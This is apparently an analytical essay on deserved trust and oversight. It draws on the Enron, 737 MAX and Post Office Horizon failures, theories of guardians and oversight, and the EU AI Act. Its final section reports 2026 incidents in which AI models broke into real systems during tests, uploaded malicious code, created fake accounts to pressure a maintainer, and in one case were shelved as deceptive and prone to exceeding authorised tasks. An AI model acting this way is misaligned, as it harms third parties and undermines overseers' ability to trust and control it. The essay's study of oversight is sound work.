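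Enron is imperfect evidence for Power's thesis. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did rely on weak controls, but some of Andersen's staff also saw the problem. According to a 2002 report by a US Senate subcommittee, Andersen told Enron's directors in 1999 that some of the company's accounting was high risk, and none of them objected. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, disputed Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from its work for the company. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Examining more transactions would not have made Andersen more willing to upset its client.

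The public warnings came from journalists and from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. They questioned Enron's accounts in early 2001. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, warned the chairman that August. In November, Enron corrected its results going back to 1997, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. The big accounting firms reviewed one another's work at that time. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen published a review by its rival Deloitte, which had found Andersen's quality controls satisfactory.

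Congress then created an independent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and reads the working papers of selected audits. For 2023, it expected that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it examined. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong, and the rate may not hold for all audits because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. The Act also required auditors to report on large companies' internal controls, so Congress responded to the failure partly with more of the auditing that Power had described.

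Some critics think that Power stretched the word "audit" too far. Mary Bowerman, Helen Raby and Christopher Humphrey (*In Search of the Audit Society*, 2000) looked at British health care, policing and schools and found a muddle of inspections and performance measures rather than one coherent movement. A more serious weakness is that Power's account gives little idea of how well audits work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that barred the board's inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to report weak controls and to doubt publicly that a client would survive. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that inspection can make auditors more willing to report problems.

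### Aircraft certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long examined part of each new aircraft design and left the rest to the manufacturer's own engineers. For decades, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they reported to the agency. In 2009, Boeing joined a newer arrangement under which it selected and managed the engineers as a unit acting on the FAA's behalf. The unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw it.

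The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing as the project went on, according to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. At first, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans (32%), which set out how Boeing would show that parts of the design met the rules. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). The FAA recorded these decisions, but it made some of them without knowing how an important part of the aircraft had changed.

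That part was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down if it pointed up too steeply. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The final version relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. The inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change.

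In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, reported that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function. The information was scattered across documents, and the FAA had delegated so much that it was poorly placed to combine it. Each reviewer could have found their own document acceptable without seeing the danger.

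Boeing also had reasons to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

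On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but their report left out important details, and the airline kept the aircraft in service. It crashed the next day, killing all 189 people on board. In December, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

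Congress kept delegation but restricted it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit and give them FAA advisers. Before delegating work on a new safety-critical feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions, including those about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose changes to safety-critical systems, and managers may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work. In 2024, an expert panel set up by the Act found that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that retaliation was still possible.

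There is a good case for delegation. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A government-appointed committee concluded in January 2020 that delegation was essential to an effective system and that the FAA would not have made the MAX safer by doing everything itself. Manufacturers' engineers often know more about a new design than anyone a regulator could hire.

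Flying also became much safer while regulators relied on such engineers. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. Much of the improvement came from better engines, training and accident investigation, so the figures show that delegation was compatible with safer flying, but not that it caused it.

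In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it began restoring that authority in stages, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement resembles the switching rules of acceptance sampling, and the FAA still checks enough aircraft to notice if standards slip.

### The Post Office and Horizon

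Self-employed sub-postmasters run most Post Office branches in Britain. Before 1999, many kept their accounts on paper and could search them for a mistake if the cash did not match. The Post Office then introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated what each branch should hold, but sub-postmasters could see only part of the data behind the figure. The Post Office generally made them repay any shortfall and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

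The courts also gave up a check at almost the same time. As Computer Weekly recounts, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was operating properly before a court used its output. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended presuming instead that computers work, and the change took effect in 2000. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the new position as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

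Proving that every cash register and telephone exchange worked was tedious and seldom affected a verdict. But in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the lawyer Stephen Mason (2025) criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from simple breath-testing devices, which have one function and are easy to test against a known sample. Horizon, by contrast, connected thousands of branches and could lose or duplicate a transaction only under unusual conditions, so it could work well in most branches on most days and still produce a false shortfall in one.

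The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, and afterwards could prosecute without having to show that Horizon worked. A sub-postmaster could in theory rebut the presumption, but the evidence of faults was in error logs that Fujitsu kept, and a defendant who did not know what had gone wrong could hardly say which records to ask for.

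Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times as shortfalls accumulated. The Post Office sued, and Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay about £26,000 for the shortfall plus £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs, and he went bankrupt.

The number of convictions should also have worried someone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives reported figures of more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. Faulty software would have produced such a rise, though the Post Office could attribute it to better accounts exposing thieves who would once have escaped. Examining the software would have cost far less than what followed.

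Sub-postmasters had to find one another before anyone took their complaints seriously. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven in 2009. In 2012, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate, but it ended their work in 2015 after they criticised it. A barrister warned the Post Office in July 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without disclosing known bugs, but the Post Office did not tell the people it had convicted. Led by Alan Bates, 555 claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so many times. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

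The public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days of hearings. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that people at the Post Office knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong while the organisation maintained that it was accurate. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal (The Independent, *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*). Volume 1 deals mainly with the harm and compensation. The rest was expected in September 2026 at the earliest (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*).

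The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence about reforming it. More than a year later, the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the House of Lords that it could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. But she feared that abolishing it outright would bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because computer evidence also includes text messages, medical records and vehicle-licensing printouts. She saw a stronger case for change where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's output.

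Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise amendment in March 2026, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have let courts accept computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would have needed no further proof. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. Levitt preferred to change the rules of court procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

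The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers. They also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. The draft concerned hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system, but the committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made in June, left the hearsay rules unchanged. Arbuthnot observed that even if the committee adopts the draft, changing court rules leaves the presumption itself in place.

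### Which conditions mattered

All three cases are famous because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often such trust fails. But they differ in who could inspect the system, what people did with early warnings, and how long the failure stayed hidden.

| | Enron's audit | 737 MAX | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection | Rival accounting firms reviewed Andersen. | The FAA inspected Boeing's work but lacked key facts. | The Post Office hired outside investigators in 2012 and dismissed them in 2015. |
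| Early warnings | Andersen overruled its own specialist. | Boeing did not pass on the 2012 simulator result. | Fujitsu's error logs seldom reached defendants. |
| Who first bore the loss | Investors and employees | Passengers and crew | Sub-postmasters |
| Time before the failure became undeniable | About four years | Less than two years | About 20 years |

Independent inspection seems to have mattered most, but only where inspectors could see the evidence. The FAA was independent of Boeing and could refuse a certificate, yet it approved an aircraft whose flight-control software FAA engineers did not fully understand. The accounting board inspects only a small share of audits, but it chooses them itself and reads the working papers, so it can discover things that it could not learn from a summary of every audit.

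Aviation's great strength is that people report near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for pilots and others to report mistakes, usually without punishment for honest ones. Each report gives investigators a chance to correct a danger before it kills anyone. Reporting also failed with the MAX, because Boeing kept its simulator result to itself and the Lion Air crew described their emergency incompletely. Even when a warning is reported, people may not act on it. By December 2018, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes had reached people with the power to ground the fleet, and they chose to wait.

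Liability was a weak deterrent in both cases. Andersen could lose its whole business over a bad audit, and eventually did, but the partners responsible for Enron also wanted to keep a client worth $52 million a year. Boeing later agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the MAX, far more than it would have cost to tell the FAA about MCAS. For decision-makers at both companies, raising the problem meant accepting a certain loss immediately to avoid a possible one later.

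Sub-postmasters were the first to pay for Horizon's errors. A false shortfall could bring money into the Post Office, so it had little financial reason to look for the error. Compensation came decades later, and taxpayers have funded most of it. By late 2025, the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* put the total at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people. Holding individuals accountable has taken even longer. *Two solicitors linked to Post Office scandal charged with misconduct* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported a referral to a disciplinary tribunal in June 2026. In October, the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board doubted whether regulators had the powers to investigate the lawyers involved, according to *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026).

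Complaints matter most when only the person harmed can see the failure. A plane crash becomes public without a complaint, but a false shortfall looks like theft to everyone else. Sub-postmasters complained from the start, first to a helpline run by the organisation accusing them and then to courts that presumed the computer was right. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how people could challenge such evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. People have little chance of being believed if the complaints process cannot obtain the records.

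An institution can also keep trusting its software after that trust has been shown to be misplaced. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which Lord Beamish told the Lords had also been faulty. He said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon, and Parallel Parliament records him complaining that it was now opposing the first Capture appeal.

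### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI vendors replace their products much faster than aircraft makers do. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, and an airline may fly the same model of aircraft for decades, so investigators can learn from one crash and fix the rest of the fleet. A vendor may replace an AI model within months. If a company needs two months of deep checks to notice that a model's fault rate has doubled, and the vendor replaces the model every four months, half of the model's life has passed before the company notices.

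Horizon, also software, shows how much two versions of one system can differ. The High Court found that the original version was not remotely robust but the version in use from 2017 was far better. The legal presumption applied equally to both. A court that judged evidence from 2005 by the later version's reliability would have been badly misled.

People harmed by AI may also have more trouble recognising that AI was the cause. Sub-postmasters knew that Horizon had produced the figure they disputed. Someone who loses a benefit payment because of a fault in AI-written code may see only an ordinary letter, and the office that sent it may not know that an AI wrote the code. Those affected will then complain to the wrong people or not at all.

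In other respects AI is easier to check. A company can give an agent thousands of test tasks overnight, while nobody can test an aircraft by flying it through a million dangerous situations. The company can also withdraw a bad change within minutes and keep a complete log of the agent's actions. A sub-postmaster with such a log, and the right to show it to an independent expert, would have had a much better chance in court.

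Financial auditing offers the closest parallel to an AI system that behaves differently under test. Enron's executives knew the accounting rules and designed deals to satisfy them on paper. The accounting board's inspectors face a milder version of this problem with auditors, so they select audits that are already finished, when the auditors can no longer change how they did the work. Checking a random sample of an agent's finished work in depth applies the same precaution, but it also requires a log that the agent cannot alter.

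## Rules and institutions that keep trust deserved

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress appointed inspectors to check auditors, whose job was to check companies. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, explains why societies keep adding guardians in this way, and why people then have to trust each new one.

### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro, an American sociologist, studied what happens when people hand their money, health or decisions to others who act for them. People who know their trustee personally can watch how the trustee behaves and punish a betrayal by going elsewhere, and those dealing with a stranger can write a contract. But a saver in a pension fund is one of thousands, sees none of the trading, and relies on a manager because they do not know what to buy. The saver cannot tell the manager what to do or judge how well the manager did. Shapiro calls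 trust in such cases impersonal.

Societies support impersonal trust by appointing guardians, who do roughly what a saver would do with more time and knowledge. Professional bodies write rules against conflicts of interest and decide who may practise. Auditors examine company accounts, and rabbinical inspectors certify kosher butchers. Insurers promise to pay if a bank or broker fails. Several guardians often cover the same trustee, so one may catch what another misses, but if one fails, others that depended on it can fail too.

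Guardians also act for people who cannot check them. Shapiro asks who guards them and answers, "Trust does." An accounting firm may earn half its revenue from one client, so an honest but unfavorable report can ruin it. Inspectors who compete for clients have a reason to soften their standards. Some swindlers seek out inspection because a pass helps them sell, and they hope for a careless or corrupt inspector. Others told investors that their money was insured by a company with an official-sounding name and a logo like that of the federal deposit insurer. The company had no assets, and often the swindlers ran it themselves. This trick works best on cautious people, who look for a guarantee before they invest.

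More guardians also make the service worse in other ways. Staff who rotate between posts have less chance to collude, but also less experience in each post. A trustee who has no discretion cannot abuse it, but people hire trustees largely for their judgement. Shapiro quotes the criminologist Donald Cressey, who told accountants that controls strict enough to prevent all embezzlement would leave a company doing very little business. A software company that required five signatures for every change would likewise get very little done.

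Shapiro argues from examples and does not measure how often guardians fail. Shapiro concedes that most guardians probably resist temptation, and leaves open why people so rarely take their many chances to cheat.

### How the regress stops

The chain of guardians need not be endless, because guardians can watch one another and outsiders can discover their failures. Institutions use rival inspectors, liability and outside access for this purpose, and each works better alongside the others.

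Liability gives an inspector a financial reason to report bad news, but only if somebody else might find what the inspector conceals. Suppose a bad report would cost the inspector future fees of F, concealing the fault would cost damages of L if it came to light, and the chance of that is q. Leaving conscience and reputation aside, honesty pays if

q × L > F

If honesty would lose an inspector $5 million in fees and exposure would bring $40 million in damages, honesty pays only when the chance of exposure is above 12.5%. Raising the damages helps little if nobody outside can see the evidence. Insurance can also remove the incentive to be honest. If an insurer would pay $36 million of the damages, even certain exposure would cost the inspector only $4 million, less than the lost fees. Shapiro reports that critics say insurance makes trustees careless, while defenders point out that an insurer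 with money at stake will set standards, inspect the books and charge careless clients more.

Outside access raises q. Courts can order a company to hand over its records, journalists can publish what employees tell them, and independent researchers can test a product after its release. These outsiders can help even if they are no more honest than the official inspector, as long as they have different interests and can obtain evidence that the inspector does not control.

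Rival inspectors help for the same reason if a rival gains from finding what the first inspector missed, but not if both are competing for the next contract from the company they inspect. Who pays the inspectors therefore matters as much as how many there are. Shapiro mentions a bond-rating firm that charged investors instead of the bond issuers. Companies that buy coding agents could similarly share the cost of a tester, who would then not depend on vendors for income.

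The chain of inspectors can end with the people a failure would harm, if they can recognise the failure and prove it. A customer who is refunded twice can tell that something is wrong without trusting an auditor. Nobody is in that position with a hidden security weakness until an attacker finds it, so somebody has to trust the last inspector.

### Rules that people can see at work

Many people affected by AI never chose to rely on it. A bank may use AI to score a loan application without telling the applicant, and if every bank does this, the applicant can hardly avoid it by going elsewhere. Knowles and Richards argue that such people are subject to AI without being its users. Their distrust puts little commercial pressure on developers because they are not the customers. They also could not assess each system separately, even with training, because there are too many.

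The public can therefore trust or distrust only what Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution", the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement within which companies develop AI. Drawing on Giddens's theory of social structure, they say that this arrangement needs shared meanings, accepted norms and the power to enforce them. For a lending system, regulators and developers would have to agree on what counts as evidence of fairness and accept a norm for how much unfairness is too much. Someone would also need the authority to withdraw a system that violates that norm. If any of these is missing, the others have little effect. Without agreed evidence, for example, nobody could show that a company had broken its published principle of fairness.

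Knowles and Richards want developers to document how they built and tested each system, mainly for expert auditors to read. Auditors' decisions could then accumulate like case law, so that later auditors would treat similar systems alike. The public would need to know only that someone competent had read the documents and could act on what they found.

Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that each person must judge the system for themselves. They still want people to be able to challenge a system in court, partly because lawsuits help settle the norms. A challenger needs records of what the system did and why its owner thought it good enough, and a simplified diagram of the model would not provide that information.

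The paper is theoretical and does not test whether visible enforcement increases trust. It also leaves open whether the enforcement people see is effective. Shapiro notes that critics accuse self-regulating professions of punishing weak and marginal members while ignoring questionable practices that are standard in the profession. A regulator that fined a few small AI companies each year and publicized the fines widely could reassure the public without examining the systems that most people encounter. People have better evidence that a regulator deserves trust if they have also seen it publish findings that a powerful company wanted to keep quiet.

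### Building distrust into oversight

Knowles and Richards want an authority that the public can trust. The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies produce trust partly by building distrust into their institutions. Citizens can trust a government more safely if elections can remove it and courts can overrule it.

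Laux distinguishes overseers by whether they can affect a decision before it is made. A doctor who considers an AI's diagnosis before choosing a treatment exercises what Laux calls first-degree oversight. Someone who hears a patient's complaint afterwards, or audits a year's diagnoses, can only correct decisions already made, which is second-degree oversight. At Meta, content moderators who decide whether to remove a post exercise first-degree oversight, while the company's Oversight Board exercises second-degree oversight by hearing appeals. In 2022 the Board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

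A reviewer who must approve code before release is a first-degree overseer, and a colleague who thoroughly checks a random sample of released changes is a second-degree one. The reviewer can prevent harm but usually works to a deadline, while the colleague has more time but may find a fault after it has done damage. In fully automated systems, the people who set the rules also shape the outcome. For example, an engineer may decide how suspicious a card payment must look before the bank rejects it. That decision influences every later rejection, even though the engineer sees none of them.

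Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six for overseeing AI. In the table's fourth principle, "competence" means legal power, not skill.

| Principle | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show that the system and its overseers can do their jobs. | A hospital tests whether its doctors notice an AI's errors before it relies on them to do so. |
| Periodical mandates | Limit how long an outside overseer serves. | A vendor has to change its auditor every few years. |
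| Collective decisions | Involve more than one person. | Two people separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it. |
| Limited competence of institutions | Give no single body all the power. | One body certifies a system, and another can challenge the certificate. |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let those affected complain, appeal or sue. | A rejected applicant appeals to someone who can reverse the decision. |
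| Transparency | Disclose how oversight works and how well. | A benefits office publishes how often its staff catch the AI's errors. |

Some of these principles conflict. An auditor who has to leave after three years has less reason to please the client, but may have only just learned how the system works. Adding people does not always improve judgement. Laux points out that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and recommends at least three for accuracy. Even a group of that size can get it wrong, as happened with the majority verdicts on blood cells.

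Laux also suggests that competition between oversight providers could keep any one of them from becoming too powerful. But providers could soften their standards to win clients, as Shapiro's inspectors do. Competition would probably work better if providers competed to find faults, for example by earning a reward for each serious fault that another provider missed.

As Laux acknowledges, the principles do more to correct bad incentives than to make overseers more capable. Reviewers who receive far more changes than they can read would gain little from a rotating auditor or a right of appeal. The principle of justification would help them most, because their employer would have to show beforehand that they could catch enough faults at that workload, and it would be unable to. But Laux wrote mainly about public bodies, and there may be nobody who can demand this of a private company.

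### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and some that are safety components in products. A coding agent working on an ordinary company's website would normally fall outside these rules.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

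- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, a further rule bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most harm.

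Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules less than a week before the first of them were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they are products, or parts of products, already covered by EU safety rules have until 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

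They did clarify an exemption for systems already on the market. Once a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be sold to private employers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption quickly, but the exemption also gives developers a reason to avoid improvements that would end it.

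The European Union also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies that provide or use AI must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it. A separate article still requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It applies from the same delayed dates as Article 14.

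Of the requirements, awareness of automation bias most directly addresses the problem of reviewers who stop checking, but it is probably the weakest. Participants in both the flight simulator and the coding experiments still missed many faults after researchers had warned them. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that experts show it too. A developer could satisfy the wording of Article 14(4) with an on-screen warning that users would soon stop noticing.

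### The objection that oversight rules protect bad systems

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments and found two faults. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight anyway, the policies legitimise systems that governments should perhaps not use at all. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame that official.

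Data protection law shows how a rule can encourage token oversight. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to escape the restriction by having a clerk approve whatever the system recommends. European regulators have said that the clerk's involvement must be meaningful and that the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but a regulator cannot easily tell from a list of approvals whether the involvement was meaningful.

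Green rejects the usual answer to this objection, which is better training and better screens. Instead, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This moves the burden of proof from critics, who rarely have access to the system, to the agency that wants to use it.

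Defenders of Article 14 have a stronger answer than proposing training. The article requires that people be able to oversee a system *effectively*, so evidence that overseers miss most of its errors suggests that the system breaks the law. On this reading, critics can cite Article 14 as grounds for removing a bad system, rather than its owner citing it as an excuse to keep the system. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too general to settle each case, since the child-protection workers in the field experiment prevented some of the harm that the algorithm alone would have done.

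But this answer depends on somebody measuring effectiveness, and Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, no time per decision and no limit on an overseer's workload. Developers of many high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. If the delayed standards require only a stop button and a training course, Green's objection will still apply. Laux proposes that the standards make companies disclose how well their human overseers perform. A standard could require repeated tests of overseers, with known errors and at their normal workload, and make a low score grounds for restricting the system. Companies would then need much the same evidence as under Green's proposal, but there would be no public vote.

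Shapiro's regress also applies to Green's own proposal, because citizens would have to trust whoever ran the experiments and wrote the justification. An agency eager to use an algorithm may choose a test that makes the algorithm look good. Public review makes that choice easier to challenge if the agency publishes its method and data as well as its conclusion.

### What outsiders learned in 2026

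In Europe, no law on human oversight yet requires AI companies to publish such evidence, so outsiders have depended largely on what the companies, their testers and their employees chose to reveal. Several disclosures in 2026 show how much outsiders can learn this way.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, according to Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no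 attempt at concealment in the four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Without Anthropic's consent, the owners of the systems might still have noticed the intrusions, and anyone could have found the malicious package. But they would have struggled to trace either to an AI test, and only Anthropic's records could show what the models had seen and how they had reasoned about it. The public therefore has some independent evidence that the break-ins happened, but must rely on Anthropic for the explanation, including the finding that the models concealed nothing.

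The UK government's AI Security Institute gave a fuller outside account of a separate incident. In a July test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the Institute describes replaying the scenario and finding that telling the model its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

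Here the testers held their own records and could repeat the test, so the public did not have to rely only on the developer's description. Outside access of this kind makes concealment risky. But testers presumably need a developer's cooperation to use a model with its safeguards off, and a company that disliked the findings might offer less access next time. The Institute's own test was also one of those that had gone wrong, so the Institute too was reporting on itself.

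OpenAI's decision in September to shelve its GPT-6.1 Astra model is harder for an outsider to assess. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Knowles and Richards want institutions to acknowledge openly when they find and discontinue harmful AI, and by that standard this was a good sign. OpenAI also gave up more by dropping a planned October release than it would have by publishing a principle.

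Outsiders could not test a model that OpenAI had not released, so the public needed somebody inside the company to talk. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI's standard is strict or this model was unusually bad, because they do not have this model's results to compare with those of earlier models. Researchers can now examine its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, but they still cannot check how much it improved on the model that failed.

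A disclosure is the strongest evidence of a company's candour when nobody else could have found the problem. If an intrusion has left traces on somebody else's computers, the company may announce it only because the news would come out anyway. Volunteering a bad result from an internal test is better evidence. But if a newspaper is about to report that result, confirming it is weaker evidence than announcing it unprompted.

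Employees can reveal problems without their employer's consent, although disclosing confidential details may damage their careers or lead to a lawsuit. The Center for AI Safety reports in *AISN #81* (2026) that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

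Robinson's departure most directly affects outsiders' grounds for trust, because they rely on the reports that Robinson's team wrote. It gives them a reason to read those reports more sceptically, but doesn't identify an error in any of them. Resigning generally makes a concern credible because the person gives up a job, but readers usually cannot inspect the evidence behind it. People who stay may disagree, or may share the concern and think they can do more from inside. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed and publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk.

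Resignations can also remove the people most likely to object next time. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the public might hear more about what happened before they left but less about what happened afterwards, unless outside inspectors gained the access these employees had given up.

### How trust breaks, or fails to

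Luhmann thought that people who cannot inspect everything watch for signs that their trust is still justified. A single lie can therefore destroy trust even if it does little damage, because people take it to reveal the other party's true character. Trust in a system usually survives a single disappointment, and is most at risk when an event seems to reveal a problem with the controls themselves. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database. The vendor would be embarrassed, but people would have reason to doubt every report it had published if an email showed that it had known of the fault for months and had asked its testers to leave it out of their report.

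Such reactions can be reasonable, because a lie to inspectors gives them reason to doubt everything else they relied on the liar to tell them. But people may respond to how striking an event is instead of how much it reveals, and a company that fears this has a reason to hide small faults. If customers treated every admitted error as a betrayal, the vendors who reported most candidly would lose the most business.

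The opposite danger is that no event is enough to make people reconsider their trust. Shapiro asks why people often ignore ominous failures, which expose a weakness in the whole system, while trivial or isolated ones cause near-panic. One possible reason is that people have no alternative when the whole system is weak. For example, customers can switch banks but can't stop using banks altogether. Repetition may also dull the response. The first report of an AI model breaking into a real company during a test was startling, but readers may give the tenth as little attention as users give the hundredth permission prompt.

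An organisation can guard against both reactions by deciding in advance which events will change what it does. If a vendor discloses that an agent acted outside its authorised limits, the organisation might cut the agent's access to live systems until it has tested its own restrictions. If the vendor has misled its testers, the organisation might go back to fully checking everything it had accepted on the testers' word. Under such rules, a bank that learned a model had broken into a company during a cybersecurity test would check its own agents' internet access that afternoon, whether or not anyone there was alarmed, but would have no reason to recheck six months of spelling corrections.
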